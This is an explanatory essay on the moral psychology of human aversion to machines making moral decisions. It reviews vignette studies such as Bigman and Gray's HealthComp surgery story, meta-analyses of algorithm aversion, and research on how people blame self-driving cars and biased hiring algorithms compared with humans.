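# Do Intuitive Aversions to Machine-Made Harms Track Real Moral Considerations?

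## The question and the way it is studied

People often object more to a harm, or to a life-and-death decision, when a machine rather than a person is behind it, even if the outcome is the same. Psychologists study this reaction mostly with pairs of short stories. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, used a pair about Jason, a child who will probably never walk again after a car hit him and injured his spinal cord. A new operation could repair the cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. In one version a doctor makes the decision, and in the other a computer program called HealthComp does. Both decide to operate, and the surgery restores Jason's control of his body. Readers still found the program less acceptable as the decision-maker, giving it an average of 2.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.43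 for the doctor.

Jason does equally well in both stories, so the readers who marked HealthComp down were responding either to something else that matters morally or to something that doesn't.

A machine-made harm is a harm that follows from a decision or action of an automated system, such as a self-driving car, a weapon, a medical program or a chatbot. Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human decision or judgment even when the machine's is as good or better. It need not involve a moral view, since a person can show it when choosing between sales forecasts. Moral aversion to machine deciders is a narrower term for rating a moral decision as less acceptable because a machine makes it.

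### Objecting beforehand and judging afterwards

Discussions of this subject often conflate two reactions. Someone who hears about HealthComp may think that a hospital should never let a program make such a choice. How bad it is when a program has already killed a patient, and who is responsible, are separate questions. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the experimental literature, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) first cover what people demand before machines may make consequential decisions, and then how people react when a machine falls short.

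People tend to be uneasy about machines making moral decisions, but they also seem less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. Someone can consistently oppose sentencing algorithms and think a biased judge is worse than a biased program, because the judge may have meant to discriminate. If a program cannot understand what it is doing, that is a reason not to let it make the decision, and plausibly also a reason to blame it less afterwards.

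Jason's story concerns objections made in advance, even though readers learn how the surgery ended. Bigman and Gray asked whether it was appropriate for the doctor or the program "to make these decisions", whether it should make them, and whether someone should forbid it from making them. They note that they studied permissibility, not blame or punishment.

### Vignette experiments

Vignette experiments use short, systematically varied descriptions of situations or persons to draw out people's beliefs and attitudes (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016, *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*). The experiments that matter here vary whether the agent is a human or a machine.

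For the Jason study, Bigman and Gray recruited 239 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one version of the story, chosen at random. They excluded 25 people who could not correctly say who had made the decision or how the surgery had gone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, politics, trust in technology and everything else, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the stories is the cause.

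Readers may have been responding to a difference other than who made the decision. An earlier version of the story, in which Jason dies, described HealthComp as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and Dr. Jones as having plenty of it, so readers might have been reacting to that description rather than to the machine. The version with the successful operation omits those phrases, which makes it a cleaner test. But readers still bring their own assumptions, such as that the doctor has examined the boy or that nobody has tried the program before. And because the rating concerned "these decisions" in general, a reader could accept that this operation went well and still worry about the next child.

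Answering a question about an event also differs from living through it. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people in Hungary how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later they invited the same people to do it. Of the 769 they could follow up, 62% consented and 21% handed the data over, and stated willingness correlated only moderately with what people did (0.28). They describe the wider evidence on whether vignette answers predict behaviour as mixed. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that people's real moral decisions could contradict their hypothetical ones, and that adding context to the scenarios brought the two closer. This gap is a serious problem for predicting whether parents would refuse HealthComp.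 It is less serious for learning what people find acceptable, though they may still judge a story with little detail differently from a real hospital case whose facts they know.

### What the ratings measure

Researchers ask about permissibility, wrongness, blame or punishment, and people do not treat these as the same question. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, yet few people would want to give them equal sentences.

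To test this, Cushman wrote stories such as one about Jenny, who is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. He varied whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Separate groups answered different questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

| Rating | Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
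|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | How much punishment should the agent get? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended almost entirely on what was in Jenny's mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended to a fair degree on whether anyone got hurt.

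Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, adds that people typically judge whether an intentional act is permissible before anyone has performed it, and whether it is wrong afterwards. Blame also applies to accidents, and takes into account who caused the harm, for what reasons, and whether they could and should have prevented it. Malle treats punishment separately, partly because researchers measure it in such different ways, from recommended jail terms to money docked in a laboratory game. Permissible and wrong are not exact opposites. In one experiment that Malle describes, 65% of people thought it permissible to divert a train so that it would kill one person instead of five. If the two judgments were exact opposites, about 35% of a second group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49% did.

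These distinctions do not always show up in people's ratings. Malle cites studies in which people gave nearly the same ratings whichever word the researchers used. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (2024) tested whether an agent's intent affects judgments of wrongness more than judgments of blame, and found no reliable difference in the first round of judgments. Cushman's result about outcomes seems better supported than the one about mental states.

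A claim that people judge machines "more harshly" than humans is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers asked, because the choice of question can change the apparent result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause of a harm than the human involved (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). Both comparisons varied considerably across the study's three conditions.

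### Cohen's d and mediation

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. In Jason's case, the averages differ by 0.72 points and the standard deviation is about 1.16, which gives a d of 0.62. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that a random reader of the doctor's version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the HealthComp version about two times in three.

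*Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis file of a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), combines 440 comparisons of responses to AI and to humans from 72 articles. The average effect size (d) is −0.21, where a negative value means a less favourable response to the AI. The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly produce a d anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. Many of these comparisons involve no moral decision, so the average is a benchmark for aversion to AI in general.

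A d measures the size of a gap but not its cause. To study causes, researchers often use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. Bigman and Gray asked participants how far the doctor or the program could think and act (agency) and how far it could feel (experience). For the successful operation, the 0.72-point gap consists of 0.66 points that run through perceived agency and 0.36 that run through perceived experience, offset by a remainder of 0.30 in the program's favour. Only the agency figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is consistent with people objecting to HealthComp because they believe it cannot think, but does not establish that as the reason.

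The analysis cannot establish that much, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but not how much mind each person saw in the decider. Someone may rate HealthComp's thinking poorly because they dislike the idea of it, or a general distrust of technology may lower both ratings. Bigman and Gray's study of a drone strike makes the first possibility plausible. Participants credited the decider with more mind when the strike succeeded than when it killed children, even though the decider was described identically. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this kind of reasoning from outcome to mind "backwards inference". Mediation analysis has failed to settle a similar dispute about blame, where, according to Malle, the patterns often fit several competing theories.

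A better method is to vary the suspected cause directly. Bigman and Gray tried to increase HealthComp's perceived experience by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe itself as able to feel emotions. People credited it with more feeling, but its permissibility rating did not rise significantly. Even a successful test of this kind would show only why people object, not whether their objections are justified.

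### Tracking

An intuition tracks a moral consideration if it arises because of that consideration and would weaken if the consideration were absent. Disgust at spoiled meat, which is dangerous to eat, offers a comparison from outside morality. If a cook turned fresh meat grey-green with harmless colouring, many people would still feel disgust, even after the cook explained the trick. Their disgust therefore responds most directly to how the meat looks. In an ordinary kitchen, meat that looks like that usually is spoiled, so disgust tracks the danger fairly well. But it is no guide to whether the coloured meat is safe to eat.

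The same test can be applied to machines by removing the consideration that supposedly explains the aversion, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the aversion weakens. In the story of Jason, the patient's result is no worse, but a good part of the aversion remains, so that part does not track the result in this case. It might still track the risk to later patients, or the absence of anyone who can answer for a mistake. Or it might be like disgust at the coloured meat, a response to an appearance that has often accompanied harm. One experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and the answer may differ between a surgical program and a weapon.

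### Three ways an aversion can matter

An aversion can matter as evidence. If people recoil from HealthComp because they have noticed that it wrongs Jason in some way they can't put into words, their reaction is a reason to think that it does. This is the role that depends on tracking, and debunking arguments attack it by claiming that what causes a belief has nothing to do with whether it is true.

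The aversion can also matter as a preference or a source of distress. Suppose HealthComp wrongs nobody, but Jason's mother is sick with worry when she learns that a program chose to operate on her son. Her distress is bad for her even if it rests on a mistake. Similarly, a dinner guest who gags at the sight of green meat has a bad evening even if the meat is safe, so a considerate host would serve something else. How much weight such feelings should get is a further question, since accommodating them may lead to more deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that if we insist on flawless machines, we lose the people whom imperfect ones would have saved.

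Finally, an aversion that many people share bears on an institution's legitimacy, meaning its standing to make decisions that bind people, including people who disagree with them. A court or public hospital that hands its decisions to a program against the settled objection of the people it serves may lose some of that standing, even if the program decides well. Bonnefon and colleagues discuss a related problem, how far the public's moral preferences should shape the rules a machine follows. They think nobody wants lay preferences alone to set policy. But they suggest that where experts reasonably disagree and the public has reached a consensus, it may be right to follow the public, provided researchers have first checked that the consensus is robust and free of prejudice.

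An aversion can therefore fail as evidence and still count in the other two ways. Proof that HealthComp wrongs no one would not make Jason's mother less distressed or, by itself, give the hospital her consent. But an aversion that counts can still be outweighed. A patient may feel real distress at having a surgeon of another race, yet few people think a hospital should change its rota to spare him.

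## How strongly people object to machines making moral decisions

### From driving to drone strikes

The successful operation on Jason produced a smaller gap than most of the other stories Bigman and Gray tried. In the simplest of their nine studies, people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program, depending on the version, would make them in a new car model. The average acceptability rating was 4.33 out of 5 for the driver and 2.80 for the program, an effect size of d = 1.60. With a gap that large, a random reader of the human version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the program version about seven times in eight.

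The parole study compared a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives with CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. CompNet also appeared in a story about a military drone over Baghdad, in which either CompNet or Colonel Jones decides to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The suspect survives, but the strike kills four children on their way to school.

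| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Surgery | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Surgery | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

The two largest gaps come from the stories without an outcome, so those readers may have expected the machine to decide badly. The parole story also mentioned the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which seem like things a person should weigh. But expected mistakes can't fully explain the gaps, because the drone gap is also large, and in that story both deciders kill the same four children. In a further study, half of the readers learned instead that the strike had killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Both deciders received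 higher ratings when the strike succeeded, by amounts that did not reliably differ, and CompNet was still rated 1.63 points lower than the colonel across the two outcomes.

Wherever Bigman and Gray measured it, the machine's perceived lack of mind statistically accounted for much of the gap. But the shares due to perceived agency (the capacity to think) and perceived experience (the capacity to feel) varied between stories. For parole, agency accounted for 0.78 of the 1.62 points and experience for only 0.18. For the drone strike that killed the children, agency accounted for 0.20 and experience for 0.86. The wording of the stories probably explains part of this difference. The drone story and the story in which Jason dies both described the machine as totally lacking in compassion, and in both, experience accounted for more of the gap than agency did. When Bigman and Gray repeated the drone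 study without that description, the effect size fell to d = 1.03 and the two shares were closer (0.42 for agency and 0.54 for experience).

A study with no machine in it provides better evidence that mind matters. Bigman and Gray randomly gave each reader one of four descriptions of Colonel Jones, which presented him as high or low in the capacity to think and high or low in the capacity to feel. His acceptance rating was 3.27 when his capacity to think was high and 2.71 when it was low. It was 3.24 when his capacity to feel was high and 2.76 when it was low. So people's beliefs about a decision-maker's mind affect whether they accept him, at least when he is human.

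### Attempts to reduce the aversion

Giving HealthComp an expressive voice had no such effect. It raised the program's perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability went only from 2.29 to 2.43. Bigman and Gray suspect that people find a machine with feelings unnerving, and that this cancelled any benefit. But the test was weak, because even the expressive HealthComp scored only about half as high for experience as Dr. Jones usually did.

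Keeping a person in charge seems more promising. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. Most apparently thought the program could contribute and objected only to its making the final decision.

Success rates had the most striking effect. In one study, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

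Bigman and Gray then ran a version in which each person rated only one decider, either Dr. Jones or the program HealthComp. The decider had been making such decisions for three years, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. This time the higher rate made no reliable difference. HealthComp scored below Dr. Jones overall (2.49 against 2.94). Even the 95% program scored a little below the 75% doctor (2.63 against 2.94), though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

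Their explanation is that the choice made the difference in expertise obvious. Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see only one. Some attributes, such as a success rate, are hard to judge in isolation. People may not know whether 95% is impressive for spinal surgery on a child, but when choosing between two deciders they can see that it is better than 75%. The people who rated one decider had also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they could have made the same comparison, but nothing in the task prompted them to. They neglected the figure for the human doctor as well as for machines. Dr. Jones's rating was the same at 75% as it was across both success rates, so he got no credit for succeeding 95% of the time.

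Participants also judged different things in the two tasks, choosing which decider was better in one and rating whether it was appropriate for a particular decider to decide at all in the other. Someone could consistently think that no program should make such decisions and still choose HealthComp when the alternative is twenty more failures in every hundred cases. The choice is the better guide to what people would want with the figures in front of them, though even then 28% preferred the doctor.

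### What the pooled studies find

Bigman and Gray collected their data before ChatGPT existed, and they did not test whether people object more to machines making moral decisions than to machines making other decisions. Later meta-analyses cover far more people and tasks.

The most useful meta-analysis for explaining why results conflict is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025), which pooled 442 comparisons from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It classified each task by whether AI seems more capable than humans at it, and by whether the task seems to require personalisation, meaning attention to what is particular about each case. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). They preferred the human in all other cases (d = −0.50).

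The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis without eight outlying results. In that analysis, people on average still preferred humans for tasks where AI seemed more capable but personalisation mattered (d = −0.43). The supplement also tests a rival idea, that people want machines for analytical tasks and humans for emotional ones, but classifying the tasks this way did not predict where people would prefer AI.

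HealthComp fits this account only partly. When its success rate was the same as the doctor's, people rejected it, as expected. But a risky operation on a child presumably calls for attention to that child, so people should still have preferred the doctor when HealthComp had the higher success rate, and they didn't. Perhaps they assumed that a program with a 95% success rate must already consider the details of each case.

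Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 comparisons covering more than 119,000 people, from consumer and professional settings. They found a small average aversion (d = −0.15). Several features of the task and the system shifted it:

| Feature | Change in acceptance of AI (d) |
|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| Task involves a moral judgment | −0.20 |
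| AI acts instead of advising | −0.34 |
| AI looks or talks like a human | −0.38 |
| Each later year of publication | +0.02 |

The penalty for human-like features fits the failure of HealthComp's expressive voice, and the penalty for acting fits the preference of the 64 people who wanted it only to advise. The yearly trend is slow enough that an aversion of 0.15 would take between seven and eight years to disappear. The trend may not apply to moral decisions, because Li and colleagues did not examine how the features interact. Acceptance could be rising for film recommendations while staying flat for parole.

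People can also trust a machine without seeing it as they would a person. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 468 comparisons of how participants responded to artificial partners and to humans who performed equally well. Trust did not reliably differ between the two, but participants saw the artificial partners as less capable of intentional action and less responsible for what happened. That may be why someone who relies on a navigation app would still object to CompNet on a parole board.

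### Moral advice and euthanasia

People seem to trust a machine less than a human who gives the same moral judgment, even when they agree with that judgment. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the two largest, people in the United Kingdom read a dilemma, gave their own answer and then saw a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group hiding in a cellar. Some advisers recommended killing the baby for the greater good, and others advised against it because killing is wrong.

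Participants trusted the AI less than the human, even though both gave the same advice in the same words. They were also less willing to rely on the AI for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. The gap in trust remained after Myers and Everett controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice.

People's expectations about future advice may be part of the explanation. Participants who agreed with a human adviser on one problem tended to expect to agree with that adviser on a different one, but agreeing with an AI did not have this effect. Participants also expected AI advice to be more utilitarian, that is, to judge acts by their total consequences, even when that means killing one person to save several. They trusted advisers less for recommending such killings, but the loss of trust was smaller for AIs, perhaps because the recommendation was less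 surprising from an AI.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) varied which decision was made in eight experiments with 5,837 participants, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. The experiments mostly concern Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. The year is 2051, and either a human doctor or an AI concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness. The doctor then switches off his life support in some versions and keeps it on in others.

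English-speaking readers' approval of switching off Andy's life support was 0.76 points higher on a seven-point scale when the doctor was human rather than an AI, and Czech readers' approval was 0.52 points higher. When the doctor kept Andy alive, approval didn't differ reliably between the human and the AI in either group. This counts against the view that people object to machines making such decisions at all, since that objection should lower approval whichever way the machine decides. It doesn't refute the view, because Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether the decision was right, while Bigman and Gray asked whether the decider should be making it. Someone might think the AI was right to keep Andy alive and still think it shouldn't have been the one deciding.

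Readers approved less of switching off life support when an AI had recommended it, even if a human doctor made the final decision. People may dislike a machine's advice when it replaces a person's but welcome it as an addition, which could explain why the 64 people wanted Dr. Jones to hear from HealthComp. HealthComp gave the doctor extra advice, whereas the AI in Andy's hospital replaced a senior human doctor who would otherwise have advised a junior one.

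Another experiment described a dying patient who is conscious, struggling to breathe and repeatedly asking to die. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the preference for a human may disappear in such cases, but their evidence is weak. Across four ways of responding to the patient, approval was still 0.43 points higher for a human doctor. The gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero only for withdrawing a respirator, where the estimate was 0.29, with a margin of error wide enough to include the gap among the Czech readers. Based on the last two experiments, the team attributes part of the aversion to doubts about the AI's competence and about whether it can explain itself. They call all eight experiments exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

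### When people favour the machine

People sometimes show the opposite preference when the decision is their own. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. Both reduce the risk of death among young children, and Hüholt and Szech paid out one donation in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant.

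In both experiments, people were more willing to delegate the decision to an AI than to another person. In the first, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second, which had much larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people still kept the decision, so the results don't show that they preferred an AI's judgment to their own.

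Hüholt and Szech think that people use the AI to shed responsibility, and persuade themselves that it is competent so that they can do so with a clear conscience. In support, they point out that participants with an AI available rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). But the reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest that some of the confidence in the AI may well have been sincere. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said that it would make a better decision and 13 mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 1 and 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. Sincere confidence does not explain why the ratings were higher when the donation was real, but the difference was small.

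Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that the preference for humans reversed when the job was to uphold moral rules that others had already set. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in this role. For example, a clothing company that has banned forced labour needs someone to check its suppliers against the ban. A human compliance officer may be under pressure from colleagues who want to keep a cheap supplier, or may gain personally from overlooking violations. Participants thought an AI was less likely to have such ulterior motives, and Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that this is why they preferred it.

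This is consistent with the objection to HealthComp. No settled rule determines whether a 5% risk of killing Jason is worth taking, so somebody has to judge, whereas the compliance officer only applies a decision others have made. Many real jobs involve both. A parole board follows rules about eligibility and also judges whether remorse is genuine, and some people want an official who can depart from the rules.

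The studies also differ in the human they compare with the machine. Dr. Jones is a doctor whose motives nobody has reason to suspect. Hüholt and Szech offered an anonymous participant with no special knowledge of charities, and Nyilasy and colleagues studied a role in which people readily suspect a human of self-interest. Because the aversion depends so much on who the human is, it must be partly a judgment about which decider will do the job better or more honestly, and not only a reaction to machines. Such a judgment can be correct.

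### What hypothetical ratings can show

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a decision. Only 7 of the 287 comparisons that Li and colleagues pooled came from real-world settings. Imagined stakes can make a preference look larger or smaller than it is. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, the AI's lead over the human delegate was about 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and about 14 when it was real. But Li and colleagues found that, after accounting for other differences between studies, acceptance of AI was 0.27 lower in studies that measured behaviour than in studies that measured attitudes. So no general correction would turn ratings of HealthComp into a forecast of what parents would do.

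Hypothetical ratings are much better at showing which details matter to people, such as whether the AI switches off Andy's life support or keeps it on, than at removing readers' doubts about whether the decider is reliable. Fear of bad decisions could still explain the low rating when Jason recovers, because one good result is weak evidence about a decider. Suppose a reader thinks HealthComp is equally likely to be a good program, whose patients survive 95% of the time, or a poor one, whose patients survive 80% of the time. After Jason survives, the probability that it is the good one is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, because most of the poor program's patients survive too. A reader who had doubts before the operation should have nearly the same doubts after it. Readers have more reason to trust Dr. Jones from the start, since they know that doctors have to train and qualify.

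Stating a success rate over three years addresses this worry more directly. In the study that did this, the gap between Dr. Jones and HealthComp was 0.45 points, compared with 0.72 when Jason recovered and 0.90 when he died. Different people took part in each study, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doubts about reliability explain part of the aversion. They may not explain all of it, since 93% of people chose the doctor when they had to pick between Dr. Jones and HealthComp with identical success rates. However, a forced choice can make even a slight preference look nearly unanimous, and some readers may not have believed the program's figure.

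## How blame differs when a machine rather than a person causes harm

Suppose a taxi hits another car at a junction and injures the person in it. According to the path model of blame, which Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, people deciding how much to blame the taxi driver first settle whether the driver caused the crash, and then whether the driver meant to. If the driver meant to hit the car, they ask why. Someone who rammed it out of anger deserves far more blame than someone who rammed it to push it clear of a runaway lorry. If the driver didn't mean to, they ask whether the driver should have prevented the crash and could have done so. A driver who was reading a text message seems blameworthy on both counts, while one whose brakes failed without warning may escape blame altogether.

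Several of these questions are hard to answer about a self-driving taxi. It is unclear whether a car can have a reason for hitting anything, and most people don't know what it can foresee. In three experiments in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, between 23% and 36% of participants explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. Most people do blame machines, but they use a slightly different standard from the one they apply to other people.

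### Intentions and outcomes

In dozens of experiments reported in *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared how people judge humans and machines, using stories ranging from car crashes to a cleaner who wipes a bathroom floor with an old national flag. Nearly 6,000 people in the United States took part, and each read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. For most of the stories, they rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. The main conclusion was that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

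Hidalgo and colleagues express this as an equation, which they fitted once to the ratings of humans and once to the ratings of machines:

wrongness = a + b(harm) + c(intention) + d(harm × intention)

Harm and intention run from 0 to 1. Wrongness runs from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 as neutral. The starting level is a, the weight of harm alone is b, the weight of intention alone is c, and d is the extra weight when harm and intention occur together. More than 27,000 responses gave these weights, rounded to two decimals:

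| Agent | b (harm) | c (intention) | d (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.51 |
| Machine | 0.35 | −0.17 | 0.30 |

Unintended harm counts about twice as much against a machine as against a person, but blame increases much more for a person when the harm is intended. Intention without harm slightly reduces blame, presumably because deliberate acts that harm nobody are often good.

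In one situation that Hidalgo and colleagues used, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In another, a hiring manager or an algorithm never selects Hispanic candidates, even when they are as qualified as the others. The harm and intention ratings below and the starting level of 0.35 are invented.

| Case | Harm | Intention | Calculation | Wrongness |
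|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, human | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 + 0.18(0.6) − 0.16(0.1) + 0.51(0.06) | 0.47 |
| Accident, machine | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 + 0.35(0.6) − 0.17(0.1) + 0.30(0.06) | 0.56 |
| Unfair hiring, human | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 + 0.18(0.8) − 0.16(0.9) + 0.51(0.72) | 0.72 |
| Unfair hiring, machine | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 + 0.35(0.8) − 0.17(0.9) + 0.30(0.72) | 0.69 |

In the accident, the human driver scores slightly better than neutral and the car slightly worse. Hidalgo and colleagues found this pattern in some of their accident stories. In the hiring case, the manager scores only slightly worse than the algorithm because the invented ratings give them equal intention. People usually see less intention in a machine. If they rated the algorithm's intention at 0.4, its wrongness would fall to 0.66.

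People weigh the factors in a moral judgment differently for machines than for humans, as Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. If they simply preferred humans, they would use the same weights for both and judge every machine action worse by the same amount.

The slogan about intentions and outcomes is too simple, though. Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, while intention alone explains at most 2%. Intention matters mainly in combination with harm, and the equation for machines includes that combination too. The weights in these equations may also not reflect causes. Participants rated harm, intention and wrongness after learning who had acted, so someone who dislikes driverless cars might have rated the injury as more harmful because the crash already seemed wrong. Hidalgo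 and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on a "heroic assumption" for this reason.

### Accidents on the road

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) studied whether people blame human and automated drivers less in situations that are harder for that kind of driver. Split-second decisions are harder for humans, but novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle, are probably harder for machines. It would therefore make sense to blame a machine less for mistakes in novel situations.

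In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was difficult. But they blamed the automated car more overall, and they made no special allowance for it in novel situations. These participants considered the car slightly more likely to make a mistake, so they can't have blamed it more because they thought it was the better driver. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may demand a higher standard from machines than they expect machines to meet, but had no data to test this.

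Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found that people sometimes make allowances for machines. Their 206 participants read six stories about near-misses and accidents, and were told that the driver, human or machine, had an impeccable safety record. In five of the stories, people blamed the autonomous system more. They blamed the human driver more in the sixth, in which a car going round a stopped bus hit pedestrians who had stepped out from in front of the bus. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to realise that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road.

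They tested this by varying how much warning the driver had. In one pair of stories, the stopped vehicle was either a bus, which hints that pedestrians are about to appear, or a lorry, which doesn't. People blamed the machine more than the human when the warning was weak, and the human more when it was strong. The statistical evidence for this reversal is modest (p = 0.03), but two other results also count against a general prejudice against machines. People didn't blame the machine more for near-misses, and their attitudes towards autonomous cars before the first experiment hardly predicted how much they blamed one.

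Blame also depends on what people know about a crash. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision between an ordinary car and either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car. When the first description left it unclear what had happened, people blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64 against 60 on a 100-point scale, d = 0.16). The difference disappeared after they learned whether the driver or the self-driving car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it.

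So part of the extra blame for machines may come from what people assume when they lack information, but not all of it can, because Franklin and colleagues had told their participants that the driver made a mistake. Learning that the crash was intentional added about 12 points of blame for the human driver but only 6 for the car. This fits Hidalgo's model, although both effects were small.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal pedestrian crashes involving cars in which a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other ready to intervene. When the standby driver caused the death by overriding a correct decision, people blamed the standby driver, with little difference between human and machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points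 in the first two experiments.

The machine was blamed less because a human was in the car. A machine that failed as the main driver received 57 points of blame if the standby driver was a human who also failed to intervene, and 68 if the standby driver was another machine, although the main driver behaved identically in both cases. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the gap in blame between human and machine was under 3 points in the largest experiment, which had 2,000 participants.

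Awad and colleagues' results are compatible with extra blame for a car that drives alone, because no human driver is there to take the blame. Two experiments cited by Stojilović and colleagues are harder to reconcile. In the first, from 2016, people blamed automated cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians, but the later one found the opposite. Both clearly described what had happened and who was at fault, so missing information doesn't explain the disagreement.

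### Biased managers and biased algorithms

People react more mildly to discrimination by an algorithm, as Hidalgo's model would predict. A manager who turns down every Hispanic candidate probably means to, or at least knows what is happening, but few people think a screening program feels ill will toward anyone.

Hidalgo and colleagues compared how people judge humans and algorithms in stories about hiring, university admissions, pay rises and policing, in which an audit found bias against Hispanic, African American or Asian people. Participants saw more intention in the humans, held them more responsible and rated their actions as morally worse. The difference in moral ratings was clearest when a university recruiter was biased against African American or Hispanic applicants. When the human or algorithm was instead fairer than the system it replaced, participants were more willing to promote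 a human than an algorithm, so humans received more credit as well as more blame.

In *Trusting machines versus humans*, however, Hidalgo writes that people rated human bias as only slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias. These ratings measured harm and wrongness, and the gap in anger might be larger.

In the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer's policies can be illegal because of their discriminatory results, whatever the employer intended. That seems right for applicants, since a rejected candidate loses the same job either way. It is reasonable to blame a hiring algorithm less than a person if the algorithm intended nothing, but that doesn't mean the discrimination matters less or that the company has less reason to stop it.

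Milder blame didn't make the algorithm welcome, either. Participants were still reluctant to replace the biased manager with a machine.

### Acting and failing to act

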